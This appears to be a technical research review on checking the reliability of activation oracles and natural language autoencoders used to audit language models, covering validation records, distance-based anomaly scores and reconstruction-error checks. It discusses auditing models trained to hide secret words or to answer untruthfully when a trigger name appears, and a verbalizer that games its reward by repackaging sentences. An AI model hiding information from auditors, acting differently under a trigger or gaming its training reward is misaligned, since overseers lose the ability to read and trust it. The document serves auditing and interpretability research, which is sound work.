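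The run's configuration should include the model name, version, fine-tuning adapter and steering vector. It should also include the software version, because a software change can alter the activations in a way that a user who checks only the target's output would not notice. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared a newer implementation of attention, a core step in the model's computation, with the one they used as a reference. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target wrote exactly the same text under both, but the activations collected for the oracle had a cosine similarity to the reference of only 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. On Qwen3-8B, the implementations agreed.

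A decoder's accuracy measured at one training checkpoint may not hold at a later one. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their evaluations improved early in NLA training, but that long training could lower scores on some auditing tasks.

### Insertion strength

After the usual rescaling, an activation oracle's software multiplies each activation by a strength, normally 1. Bauer and colleagues found that inserting activations at a higher strength improved their oracle's score on a test for invented details from 79% to 85%, and they recommend doubling the standard strength. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp ran four already trained oracles at five strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 and took the most common answer. For every oracle, the accuracy of that answer was within one percentage point of the accuracy at normal strength. Taking the most common answer can hide one bad setting, but moderate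 changes in strength don't seem to ruin an oracle's accuracy on average.

NLAs may be more sensitive to the activation's length. Their software scales the activation to a fixed length, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths in a large body of text. They describe the verbalizer as meaningfully sensitive to this length but don't report how much accuracy a poor choice loses, and they did not retune it during reinforcement learning.

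Insertion strength is the easiest dimension to get right, since the user can copy it from the released configuration. The user should also copy the insertion layer and whether the software adds the activation to the hidden state or replaces the hidden state with it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Llama-3.3-70B to receive activations at layer 0 instead of layer 1, scores were 1–11% lower.

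### Wording of the question

The 10% shifts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw came from ordinary rewordings of the questions they put to question-answering oracles built from an NLA. On a task about deliberately poor answers, for instance, one version was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The NLA itself has a fixed prompt, so the wording dimension does not apply to NLAs.

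Rewording can shift results on yes/no questions even more. According to Bauer and colleagues, asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUROC stays fairly stable. So the wording seems to affect how readily the oracle answers "Yes" more than what it can read from the activations. The answer format matters too. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle's accuracy rose from 23% to 53% when it had to choose among the 20 candidate words instead of writing freely.

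A user should compare the question word for word with the ones in the evaluation. Published accuracies may overstate how well the method handles a new wording, because Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported the one that did better on validation prompts. If nobody has tested the question, asking it several ways takes little effort. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". The experimenters put the two options in both orders, averaged the results and repeated the question at three depths.

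### Successes outside the training range

The evidence so far favors caution, but decoders have also given useful results on activations quite unlike their training examples. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a home country, a favorite food and four other attributes. They shuffled the attributes so that a name gave no clue to them. Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice. The fine-tuned model then read only "My name is" and the name. Their decoder, an oracle trained on the original model, was given the activations and asked for an attribute. Neither the text nor the oracle's weights contained the answer, so the oracle could only guess it or read it from the activations.

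On the open models, oracles with the full training got about 14% right, against about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to about 55% on yes/no versions, close to chance. Knowledge this fragile may be hard for any method to find in an activation, so the oracles may not be the only cause of the low scores.

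Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles further from the training data by subtracting the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompt, which asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Models never compute such differences as activations, and the oracles had not trained on them. An auditing agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. It averaged about 2 out of 5, enough to name the general subject (risky financial advice, for example). That matched a method designed for these difference vectors. The agent probably could not have scored higher, because only one of the six fine-tuned models misbehaved noticeably outside its subject. But agents without any interpretability tool did only slightly worse, so the oracle helped only modestly.

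*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports some signal on tasks close to the training data and little practical benefit on safety tasks further away. But distance from the training data doesn't fully determine whether an oracle works. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle nearly failed at a layer it was trained on, and other oracles recovered facts from models absent from their training data.

### Was the auditing NLA out of distribution?

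The most striking success was the audit of a Haiku 3.5 model whose developers had trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA on generic text that included none of these documents. Even on generic prompts, the NLA's descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, and sometimes named the Oxford paper. Auditing agents with the NLA could find the cause of the model's behavior without access to the model's training data.

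The NLA was tested on text outside its training range, but the target model was familiar because the NLA began as a copy of it. That copy had already learned about the study before NLA training started. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this implicit knowledge and interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the model already knew. The result can fairly be called generalization beyond the NLA's training text, but calling the whole decoder out of distribution is too strong. The oracles in the biography test had no such prior knowledge, so their 14% is cleaner evidence of reading unfamiliar activations, though a much weaker performance.

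The shared knowledge also makes the description harder to interpret. A verbalizer trained on information about the study could recover from the activation only that the target is adding chocolate to a recipe, one of the 52 preferences, and add the Oxford paper from its training. The claim would be right about how the model came to behave this way but would be a poor report of the activation.

The NLA from the later layer offers some evidence that the verbalizers were not simply adding prior knowledge to their descriptions. It presumably began with the same knowledge, yet its descriptions mentioned the specific habits and not reward models. However, the two NLAs were trained separately, and the earlier-layer NLA's mentions of reward models rose and fell during training for reasons that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain. A more direct test would start an NLA from the original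 Haiku 3.5. If it described reward-model bias in general terms, that information could not have come from prior knowledge of the study.

Building a decoder from the audited model can also make it less reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) built oracles from models that had learned to hide a word, and found that these oracles had a blind spot for that word. On models trained to refuse any request for the word, they also gave their answers with higher confidence than an oracle built from the original model. The record should therefore include the model the decoder was built from, along with its training text.

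### What a validation record should list

Much of this information is already scattered across papers, appendices and code. The table gathers it for one case, the Qwen3.6-27B oracle on the secret-word task.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decoder, starting model and training | adapter on the original Qwen3.6-27B; one pass over about a million examples |
| Target models | 20 copies, each fine-tuned to hide one word; no steering |
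| Layer | 48 of 64 |
| Token positions and number of activations | last 10 tokens of the prompt |
| Kind of text | 100 short chat messages, such as "Hint me" |
| Insertion | added at the oracle's layer 1, strength 1 |
| Question and answer format | three wordings, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"; free text |
| Software | version 2 of the attention code, 16-bit numbers |
| Accuracy and sample size | 23% of 6,000 samples; from 5% to 50% depending on the word |

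A record needs a separate accuracy for each tested combination, including those where accuracy was low. If it listed "layers 16 to 48" on one line and "Qwen and Gemma models" on another, a user might conclude that every pairing had been tested and worked equally well, and would miss the 6% accuracy at layer 32. With separate accuracies, a user whose case differs from a tested combination in one entry can see which entry differs and look for evidence on how much it matters.

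A record for an NLA needs to include the reconstruction score, separate rates of true claims for themes, names and details, and the judge and rules used to measure those rates. It should also state whether anyone has tested claims about the target model's reasoning. It does not need to include a question.

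## Measuring how unusual an activation is

Two runs can match in every entry of a validation record and still produce quite different activations, for example when one text is an ordinary chat message on a strange subject. A distance score is meant to catch such cases by measuring how much a new activation differs from activations in the validated range.

Nearly all the evidence on whether the score also predicts false descriptions comes from work on other kinds of model.

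### From a reference set to a flag

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a reference set of activations from the examples on which researchers measured the decoder's accuracy.
2. Fit a summary of the set, such as the average activation and how much the activations vary around it in each direction.
3. Compute the distance of the new activation from that summary.
4. Flag the activation if its distance is above a chosen percentile of the distances of ordinary activations, often the 95th.

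The percentile should come from reference activations that played no part in step 2, because a summary fits its own data too well. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give a convenient formula for ranking a new score against held-out ones. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the held-out distances and $t$ is the new one,

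$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge t\}}{1 + n}$$

Suppose there are 999 held-out activations and 19 of them are at least as far out as the new one. Then $p$ is 20/1000, or 0.02, and a 5% cutoff flags the new activation. If the new activation comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the cutoff flags it at most 5% of the time, whatever shape the distribution has. With fewer than 19 held-out activations, $p$ is always above 0.05, so the cutoff flags nothing.

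Li and colleagues apply the formula to scores based on a model's answers rather than its activations. Their held-out set contains only questions that the model answers correctly, so their cutoff limits the share of correct answers that get flagged. A range check should use all the validation examples, right and wrong, because activations from ordinary text are within the validated range even when the decoder describes them incorrectly. Its cutoff then limits the share of in-range activations that get flagged. Neither cutoff limits how many errors go unflagged, and choosing a cutoff on that basis requires labelled errors.

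### Mahalanobis distance

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the usual variation in that direction. If $\mu$ is the mean of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix (which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), the squared distance is

$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

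In an example with two uncorrelated coordinates, the activations have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so the formula becomes $x_1^2/4 + x_2^2/0.25$. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9. If the reference activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99. The check therefore flags (0, 1.5), which is 3 standard deviations from the mean along the second axis, and passes (3, 0), which is only 1.5 standard deviations away along the first axis despite being twice as far from the mean in a straight line.

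If the reference distribution is Gaussian, the negative log density $-\log p(x)$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}D^2(x)$ plus a constant, so a large distance means that the distribution rarely produces such an activation. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the cutoff should come from held-out examples rather than a statistical table.

Real activations also have thousands of coordinates. With 4,000, the covariance matrix has about 8 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a validation set of 500 examples. The reference activations then don't vary in some directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the formula would divide by zero. One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. Another is to drop the directions without variation, but then all 500 examples normally get the same distance, so a percentile computed from them would be meaningless. Dropping them also discards whatever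 is new about an activation in those directions.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the reference activations form one cluster. If they instead form two tight clusters around (−2, 0) and (2, 0), their mean is (0, 0), so an activation at (0, 0) gets a distance of zero even though no reference activation is near it. *Rainproof* (2022) found several clusters in the hidden states of translation models and showed a case in which the distance failed for this reason. Classifiers avoid the problem by fitting one summary per class. A decoder has no classes, but fitting one summary per kind of text or per token position would help in a similar way.

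### Relative distance, neighbours and residuals

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance from a background set, which covers text of many kinds:

$$D^2_{\text{rel}}(x) = D^2(x;\, \mu, \Sigma) - D^2(x;\, \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the background. A negative score means the activation is closer to the reference set than to text in general. The subtraction removes variation common to all text, but it can also hide an activation that is far from both the reference set and the background, because the two large distances cancel.

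The nearest-neighbour distance does without a mean. If $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference activation to $x$, the score is

$$d_k(x) = \|x - x_{(k)}\|_2$$

In the example with two clusters, this score is about 2 at (0, 0), far above its value inside either cluster. However, it needs a dense reference set, and it is also high for ordinary activations in sparse regions. The local outlier factor, a related score, corrects for the second problem by comparing the density of points around the activation with the density around its neighbours. Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If an activation had 4,000 independent coordinates with variance 1, nearly every pair of activations would be between 86 and 93 apart, so the nearest neighbour would be hardly nearer than the others. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, which weakens the effect.

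The last score uses principal components, the directions in which the reference activations vary most. Let the columns of $V$ be the leading components, each of length 1. The residual is what remains of an activation after removing its part along those components:

$$R^2(x) = \left\|(x - \mu) - VV^\top(x - \mu)\right\|_2^2$$

A large residual means the activation contains something the reference set mostly lacks. An extreme value along a leading component adds nothing to the residual, so this score misses it.

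The table shows three of the scores for the original example with one cluster, assuming that the background has a variance of 4 on both axes and that the residual leaves out only the first axis.

| Activation | Squared Mahalanobis | Relative | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 8.44 | 2.25 |
| (8, 0) | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% cutoff | 5.99 | 3.60 | 0.96 |

All three scores flag (0, 1.5), but only the plain Mahalanobis distance flags (8, 0), which is four standard deviations out.

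### What changes when a decoder reads the activation

Oracles and NLAs both rescale activations (to length 1 in Lek and colleagues' setup), so a distance computed from the raw activation could flag it for its length, which the decoder never receives. If the reference activations centre on (10, 0), again with variances of 4 and 0.25, an activation at (20, 0) has a squared distance of 25. After rescaling, it is identical to the average activation, so the decoder would write the same description for both. Dividing every activation by its length before fitting the summary and before scoring fixes this. An unusual length may still point to a fault in the extraction code, so it is worth checking separately.

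Each layer needs its own reference set, because a typical activation at layer 48 may be very unusual for layer 16. Different kinds of token positions also need separate sets, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the words in the middle of a sentence. If an oracle reads 50 activations at once, the user gets 50 distances. Averaging them can hide one very unusual activation, and taking the largest raises more false alarms, so the cutoff has to come from reference examples that also contain 50 activations each.

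A few coordinates with high variance can dominate some scores. If one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and a thousand others have a variance of 1, that one coordinate accounts for about 91% of the average squared distance from the mean, and a nearest-neighbour search depends mostly on it. Standardizing each coordinate, which Lek and colleagues do before training a variant of the NLA, removes the imbalance. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for it automatically, but a tiny change along a direction with almost no variation can then dominate the score. If the decoder ignores that direction, the change has no effect on the description.

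The reference set should consist of validation examples and not just training text. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was only 6% accurate on layer 32 despite training on it. Activations from that layer would look ordinary against either kind of reference set, but with validation examples the user would also have the accuracy figure, and would know not to trust a description just because the activation looks ordinary.

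Validation sets are often too small to estimate the covariance well. A reasonable compromise is to estimate it from a larger set of unlabelled text, run through the same target model at the same layer and positions, and to take the mean and cutoff from the validation examples. The examples held back for the cutoff should come from different conversations than those used for the mean, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and would make the held-out distances too small.

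Whichever reference set is used, an activation gets the same score for every question asked about it. But an oracle may be reliable on "Is this a positive sentiment?" and unreliable on "Why did the assistant refuse?" The user therefore still has to check the question's wording and format against the record.

### Summaries and translations

Distance can separate texts by source without predicting quality, and the clearest evidence for this comes from older models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC news articles. They averaged the model's final-layer hidden states over each input text, then fitted one Gaussian to the averages for 10,000 BBC articles and a background Gaussian to those for 10,000 web pages. They used AUROC to measure how well the distances separated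 new BBC articles from other texts. AUROC here is the chance that a text from elsewhere gets a larger distance than a BBC article.

| Source of the other texts | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| 38 news publications | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Detection is nearly perfect for casual dialogue and harder for other news, where the relative distance helps most. A simple classifier trained to tell the BBC articles from the background did even better than the relative distance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.997. But its scores for other news and casual dialogue were similar, while the relative distance put other news between the BBC articles and the dialogue.

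Ren and colleagues also checked whether the distances predicted the quality of the summaries. Crowd workers rated summaries of BBC articles and of three other sources from 1 to 5. The researchers compared distances with ratings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all four sources, the relative distance of the summary (computed from the hidden states the model produced while writing) had a τ of 0.385 with the human ratings. Ignoring ties, the summary with the smaller distance was rated higher in about 69% of pairs. For BBC articles alone, τ was only 0.053, or about 53% of pairs. For distance measured on the input text, τ was lower, at 0.336 overall and 0.015 for BBC articles.

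So the distance separated texts well by source, and the model summarized some sources better than others. Among familiar articles, the distance was almost useless for finding bad summaries. If activation decoders behave the same way, a distance score will do little to identify errors on ordinary text, where around nine in ten claims from some NLAs lack support.

Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns its own output a lower probability, had the opposite strengths. Its τ with the ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on one of the dialogue datasets. Across all sources, combining perplexity with both distances in a linear regression raised τ from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.422. The gain was smaller on translation, where distance alone beat perplexity only when the user discarded more than about 65% of the translations.

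In the translation tests, legal texts came from a different collection than the training data but did not score as unusual on the relative distance (the AUROC was 0.389, worse than chance). Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so although the score failed to detect the different source, flagging these texts would have been a false alarm for a user who only wanted to avoid bad translations.

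### Anomaly detection on activations

Research on anomaly detection comes closer to scoring the activations that a decoder would read. Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly, except when the prompt contained the name "Bob", when they followed an unreliable rule instead. A detector fitted only to normal behaviour identified the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

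That test was too easy, since a detector could succeed by responding to the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for the normal character and 16 for the unreliable one. The detectors were fitted to easy questions with four of the normal names, then tested on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. The plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier update from EleutherAI gives 0.871 for Mistral.

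The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. On Llama, they averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic datasets but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the five others, which is about chance. For three of those five, the model hadn't properly learned to behave differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, which covered city populations and sentiment, but the detectors mostly failed there too.

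EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that the distance between the two characters' average activations, relative to the overall variation, explained the results well. A distance score can't detect unusual behaviour that hardly changes the activations. The group called the results discouraging and put the work aside.

Using a different score rarely helped. Johnston and colleagues found that results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. A normalizing flow, a trained density model that can fit much more complicated shapes than a Gaussian, had an AUROC of 0.581 on Llama when they used its density directly. The relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain one in their preliminary tests, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference, since Ren and colleagues compared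 texts from different sources, while Johnston and colleagues took normal and unusual prompts from the same datasets.

EleutherAI also measured the Mahalanobis distance along the leading principal components alone. This lowered the average AUROC on Mistral from 0.871 to 0.796, so some of the useful signal was outside those components. On the population questions, single layers had an average AUROC of 0.635, but summing the scores from all layers gave 1.000. A user of an NLA could also sum scores across layers, although an unusual activation at a layer the NLA doesn't read may have no bearing on its description.

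The unreliable character's rule sometimes gives the right answer. When Johnston and colleagues used only questions on which both characters would agree, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.790 on questions where they would disagree. The score was detecting an unusual state in the model, whether or not that state led to an error.

The measure also responds to changes unrelated to behaviour. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy examples had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false". That shift was an accident of how the difficulty levels were defined, and the detectors did badly on this dataset with both models. A decoder's user could face the same problem if every validation example happened to be short, say, or to end in a question mark.

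### Hallucination detection without a reference set

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from out-of-distribution detection to false answers. It treats each step of text generation as a classification, in which the model picks one token from its vocabulary. Its better score measures how far the model's last hidden state is from the point where the model would pick a different token. For each alternative token, the method divides the difference between the chosen token's score and the alternative's score by the distance between their weight vectors. It averages the results over the most likely alternatives, adjusts for the length of the hidden state, and averages again over the whole answer. A small value suggests that the model was close to writing something else.

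On three reasoning datasets, this score separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.72 to 0.78 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Perplexity achieved 0.63 to 0.73 for Llama and 0.62 to 0.72 for Qwen. Because these are real answers with known errors, the result is better evidence about mistakes than tests of source detection are.

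However, the score doesn't use a reference set. Liu and colleagues argue that estimating statistics from a language model's training data is impractical, because the data are too large and varied and often secret. In one test, they used a different score that depends on the average hidden state. When they estimated that average from example questions, the score's AUROC was 0.628, slightly below perplexity's 0.632. When they instead used a value derived from the model's weights, which is zero for this model, the AUROC rose to 0.661. This result comes from one dataset and one small model, but it doesn't support the idea that distance from familiar examples is what predicts errors.

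For an activation decoder, this method would score the decoder's own hidden states as it writes rather than the activation it was given, so it would measure the decoder's confidence. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as many oracle answers are.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to score activations against a validation set and then compare the scores with a decoder's errors. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, but none was a distance. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did well on seven classification datasets held out of training, including news topics and language identification. Those datasets would be useful for counting false alarms, but without distances we can't tell how many correct answers a check would have flagged.

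Most of the materials for the experiment already exist. For oracles, the secret-word task has known answers, and Bauer and colleagues have released their evaluation tasks, including one that tests whether an oracle is completely wrong about the subject of a text. For NLAs, Dingeto audited 1,517 claims that a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B generated about ordinary web text, and Lek and colleagues' procedure could label many more.

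An experimenter would divide the validation examples into three parts, one for fitting the summary, one for setting the cutoff and one for testing. The simplest test is to check, within the validated range, whether descriptions of more distant activations contain more errors when layer, position, kind of text and question are held fixed. For an NLA, the outcome should be the share of false claims in each description. Counting each claim as an independent result would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the claims in a description share one distance.

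The next tests would go outside the range by changing one thing at a time, such as the layer, the kind of text or the fine-tuning of the target model. For each change, the experimenter would record how much the distances changed and how much the accuracy fell. Some changes should move the activations a lot without reducing the decoder's accuracy, which would cause false alarms. Others may reduce its accuracy while barely moving the activations, so the distances would not reveal the problem.

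Pooling the results could be badly misleading. Suppose a decoder is right on 70 of 100 familiar activations and on 30 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that every unfamiliar activation has a larger distance than every familiar one, but that distance is unrelated to correctness within each group. The pooled AUROC is still 0.70, even though distance wouldn't help someone who already knew which group an activation came from. Ren and colleagues' drop from 0.385 to 0.053 looks like a real example. On the secret-word task, the hidden word could cause the same problem, because oracles find some words far more often than others and a distance score might only tell the target models apart. The evaluation therefore needs a separate AUROC for each word.

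The test also needs enough descriptions of both kinds, correct and wrong. With 100 of each, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a result of 0.57 could easily be luck. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 0.02. Many NLAs make mostly false claims, so correct descriptions may be harder to collect.

Finally, the experimenter should check whether distance adds information beyond the warnings a user already has, namely the settings in the validation record and the decoder's own confidence. In the summarization tests, distance did add information beyond perplexity, mainly when the texts came from several sources. A distance score seems most likely to be useful to an auditor who runs a decoder on new kinds of transcript, because that situation is similar.

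## Turning the description back into an activation

A distance score depends only on the activation, so it would be the same whatever the decoder wrote. An NLA's reconstructor provides a check on the text itself by turning the description back into an activation. A large difference from the original activation is a warning that the description may be confabulated. The check takes little compute because the reconstructor reads the description only once, and it requires no source text, labels or judge. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate, since the reconstructor can still produce the right activation from a false description.

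### The error of a whole description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale activations to length 1 before measuring the error. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the two:

$$e(h, z) = \|h - \hat{h}(z)\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The error is 0 when the original and reconstructed activations point the same way, about 0.27 when they are 30 degrees apart, and 2 when they are perpendicular. To use the error as a warning, a user computes it for descriptions from the validated range, chooses a cutoff, and distrusts new descriptions whose error exceeds it.

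The error is good for detecting large mismatches. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, swapping in another activation's description increased the angle by 23.86 degrees. A cutoff on the error would easily catch a bug that paired descriptions with the wrong transcripts.

A true description can also produce a large error. "A passage about a bakery" may be true, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes one bakery text from another, so the reconstruction will probably be poor. Unfamiliar wording can also cause a large error. Dingeto gave the reconstructor of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA the source text instead of a description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the source text scored 0.27 and the NLA's descriptions scored 0.84. The check would therefore flag the source text, which contains no false claims about itself, and pass descriptions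 that contain many. Dingeto thinks the reconstructor's familiarity with the style of descriptions explains part of the gap, but not most of it.

The check doesn't suit oracles that answer short questions, because an answer like "Yes" contains too little information to rebuild an activation. Chalnev trained a decoder for the round trip independently of the NLA work. He reports in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026) that its outputs were often plausible but lost a lot of information, and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

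### Deleting or reversing one claim

A description may contain a dozen claims but has only one error, which can't tell a reader which claims to distrust. To score a single claim, researchers change that claim, leave the rest of the description alone and measure how much the error grows:

$$\Delta(c) = e(h, z_{\text{changed}}) - e(h, z)$$

They can delete the claim or replace it with a false alternative. If $\Delta(c)$ is large, the reconstruction depends on the claim. If it is near zero, the reconstruction gives no support to the claim, which a user could treat as a warning.

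Suppose the bakery description from earlier has an error of 0.30. Deleting the claim that the passage is about a bakery raises the error to 0.55, deleting the opening year raises it to 0.31, and deleting the prize lowers it to 0.29. If the check flags any claim whose deletion raises the error by less than 0.05, it flags the year and the prize, which are both wrong. But it would also flag the correct year if the reconstructor made equally little use of it. Repetition can also cause false alarms, because if the description mentions the bakery four times, deleting one mention may not change the error.

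Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in their deletion test that removing a true claim increased the error more, on average, than removing a false one. Removing a false claim also increased the error more when the claim was related to the text. Both trends were noisy within individual transcripts, and they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". They don't give an AUROC, but a real difference in averages can still be of little use for judging a single claim. Suppose deletion raises the error by an average of 0.02 for true claims and 0.01 for false ones, and both increases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The AUROC would then be only about 0.56.

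Dingeto used reversal on 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The reconstruction depended on very few of them. The score fell by more than 0.02 for 4.2% of claims, more than 0.05 for 2.1% and more than 0.10 for 1.6%. Dingeto treats these shares as lower bounds because reversal isn't very sensitive. In a control using a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time.

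Reversal would therefore flag almost every claim if it were used as a warning. In another experiment, Dingeto found that about 75% of the claims in randomly sampled descriptions were false. If the same share of the audited claims were false, about 380 were true. Only about 32 audited claims passed at the middle cutoff, so even if all of those were true, the check would have flagged more than nine in ten of the true claims.

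The result also depends on which language model writes the reversals. One model changed exactly one claim in only 68.4% of its edits. Most of its bad edits also rewrote nearby material, which made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims. A second model, which Dingeto used for the audit, got 99.3% of its edits right. Replacing the claim's words with neutral filler gave results that agreed almost perfectly with those from proper reversals, so a user can score a claim with one extra pass through the reconstructor and no editing model.

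Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The rewarded score rose, but the independent audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and repackage its sentences.

### False names that find the right activation

A false claim can help the reconstructor, as the garbled versions of the name Grizzell showed. A description that left out the name would be more truthful but might give a larger reconstruction error.

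The geometry makes false details even harder to detect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared descriptions with fluent alternatives that contained a false claim. The false claim moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error (87.8 degrees for one-token edits), which hardly changes the reconstruction's distance from the original activation. For example, if the reconstruction is 30 units from the original activation and an edit moves it 2 units sideways, the new distance is $\sqrt{30^2 + 2^2}$, or about 30.07. A fluent false alternative increased the angle between the reconstruction and the original activation by 0.06 degrees, roughly 400 times less than the description of a different activation did.

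The paper still concludes that reconstruction contains a weak signal of truth, because the original description scored better than its altered copy somewhat more often than chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance, so the signal may not exist.

### The lowest error a reconstructor can reach

The reconstructor used in these tests might be too weak to detect false details. Lek and colleagues show that even an ideal reconstructor would ignore some of the information in a description.

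A verbalizer may write the same description $z$ for many different activations. The reconstructor sees only $z$, so it has to give one answer $u$ for all of them. If everything has length 1, the squared error for an activation $H$ is $2 - 2H \cdot u$. Averaged over the activations compatible with the description, this becomes $2 - 2\mu(z) \cdot u$, where $\mu(z)$ is their average. The best answer points in the direction of $\mu(z)$, which gives

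$$\min_{\|u\|_2 = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|H - u\|_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|_2$$

The lowest achievable error therefore depends only on the average of the compatible activations, and not on how they are spread around it.

Lek and colleagues' example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. The first two rows of the table are theirs, and the others follow from the same formula.

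| Description | Activations still possible | Length of their average | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, because each rules out two of the four activations. But right and left cancel out, so "horizontal" has the same error as no description. A user with a cutoff of 1 would reject the description "horizontal" even when it was true.

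The formula also doesn't measure whether a description is true. If a verbalizer always wrote "up" for the activation pointing right and "right" for the one pointing up, an ideal reconstructor would learn the swap, and the error would be 0 for both activations even though both descriptions were false.

Exact cancellation is probably rare among real activations, which have thousands of coordinates. The example shows that a true and useful description can get no credit, but not how often this happens.

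### What the training curves show

In Lek and colleagues' training runs, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They measured this by comparing the FVE with an index of confabulation and writing defects. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. If $R(t)$ is the assertion risk at step $t$ and $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per description, the index is

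$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

Writing defects, such as unclear sentences, contradictions within a description and needless repetition, appear to account for most of the rise. On Gemma-3-12B, these defects at least roughly doubled over training, while assertion risk grew by about a sixth at most. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence about false claims than they first seem.

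They also compare training checkpoints rather than individual descriptions. Each point is an average over many descriptions at one checkpoint, and two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated across checkpoints. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the error on one activation predicts a false description of it. For example, the descriptions with the smallest errors could be the most truthful ones at every checkpoint, while training reduces all the errors and adds a few false names to every description. The averages would still show the correlation that Lek and colleagues found.

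Comparisons between NLAs also don't show whether reconstruction error can separate better from worse descriptions by the same NLA. Zhang and Turner started one NLA on false summaries, and it reconstructed activations almost as well as their ordinary one, so a good FVE doesn't guarantee that an NLA's descriptions are accurate.

A direct test would be to label the claims in each description from one finished NLA and check whether descriptions with larger reconstruction errors contain more false claims. Nobody seems to have published this test, although Lek and colleagues' labelling procedure would make it fairly easy.

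### Tests for hidden codes

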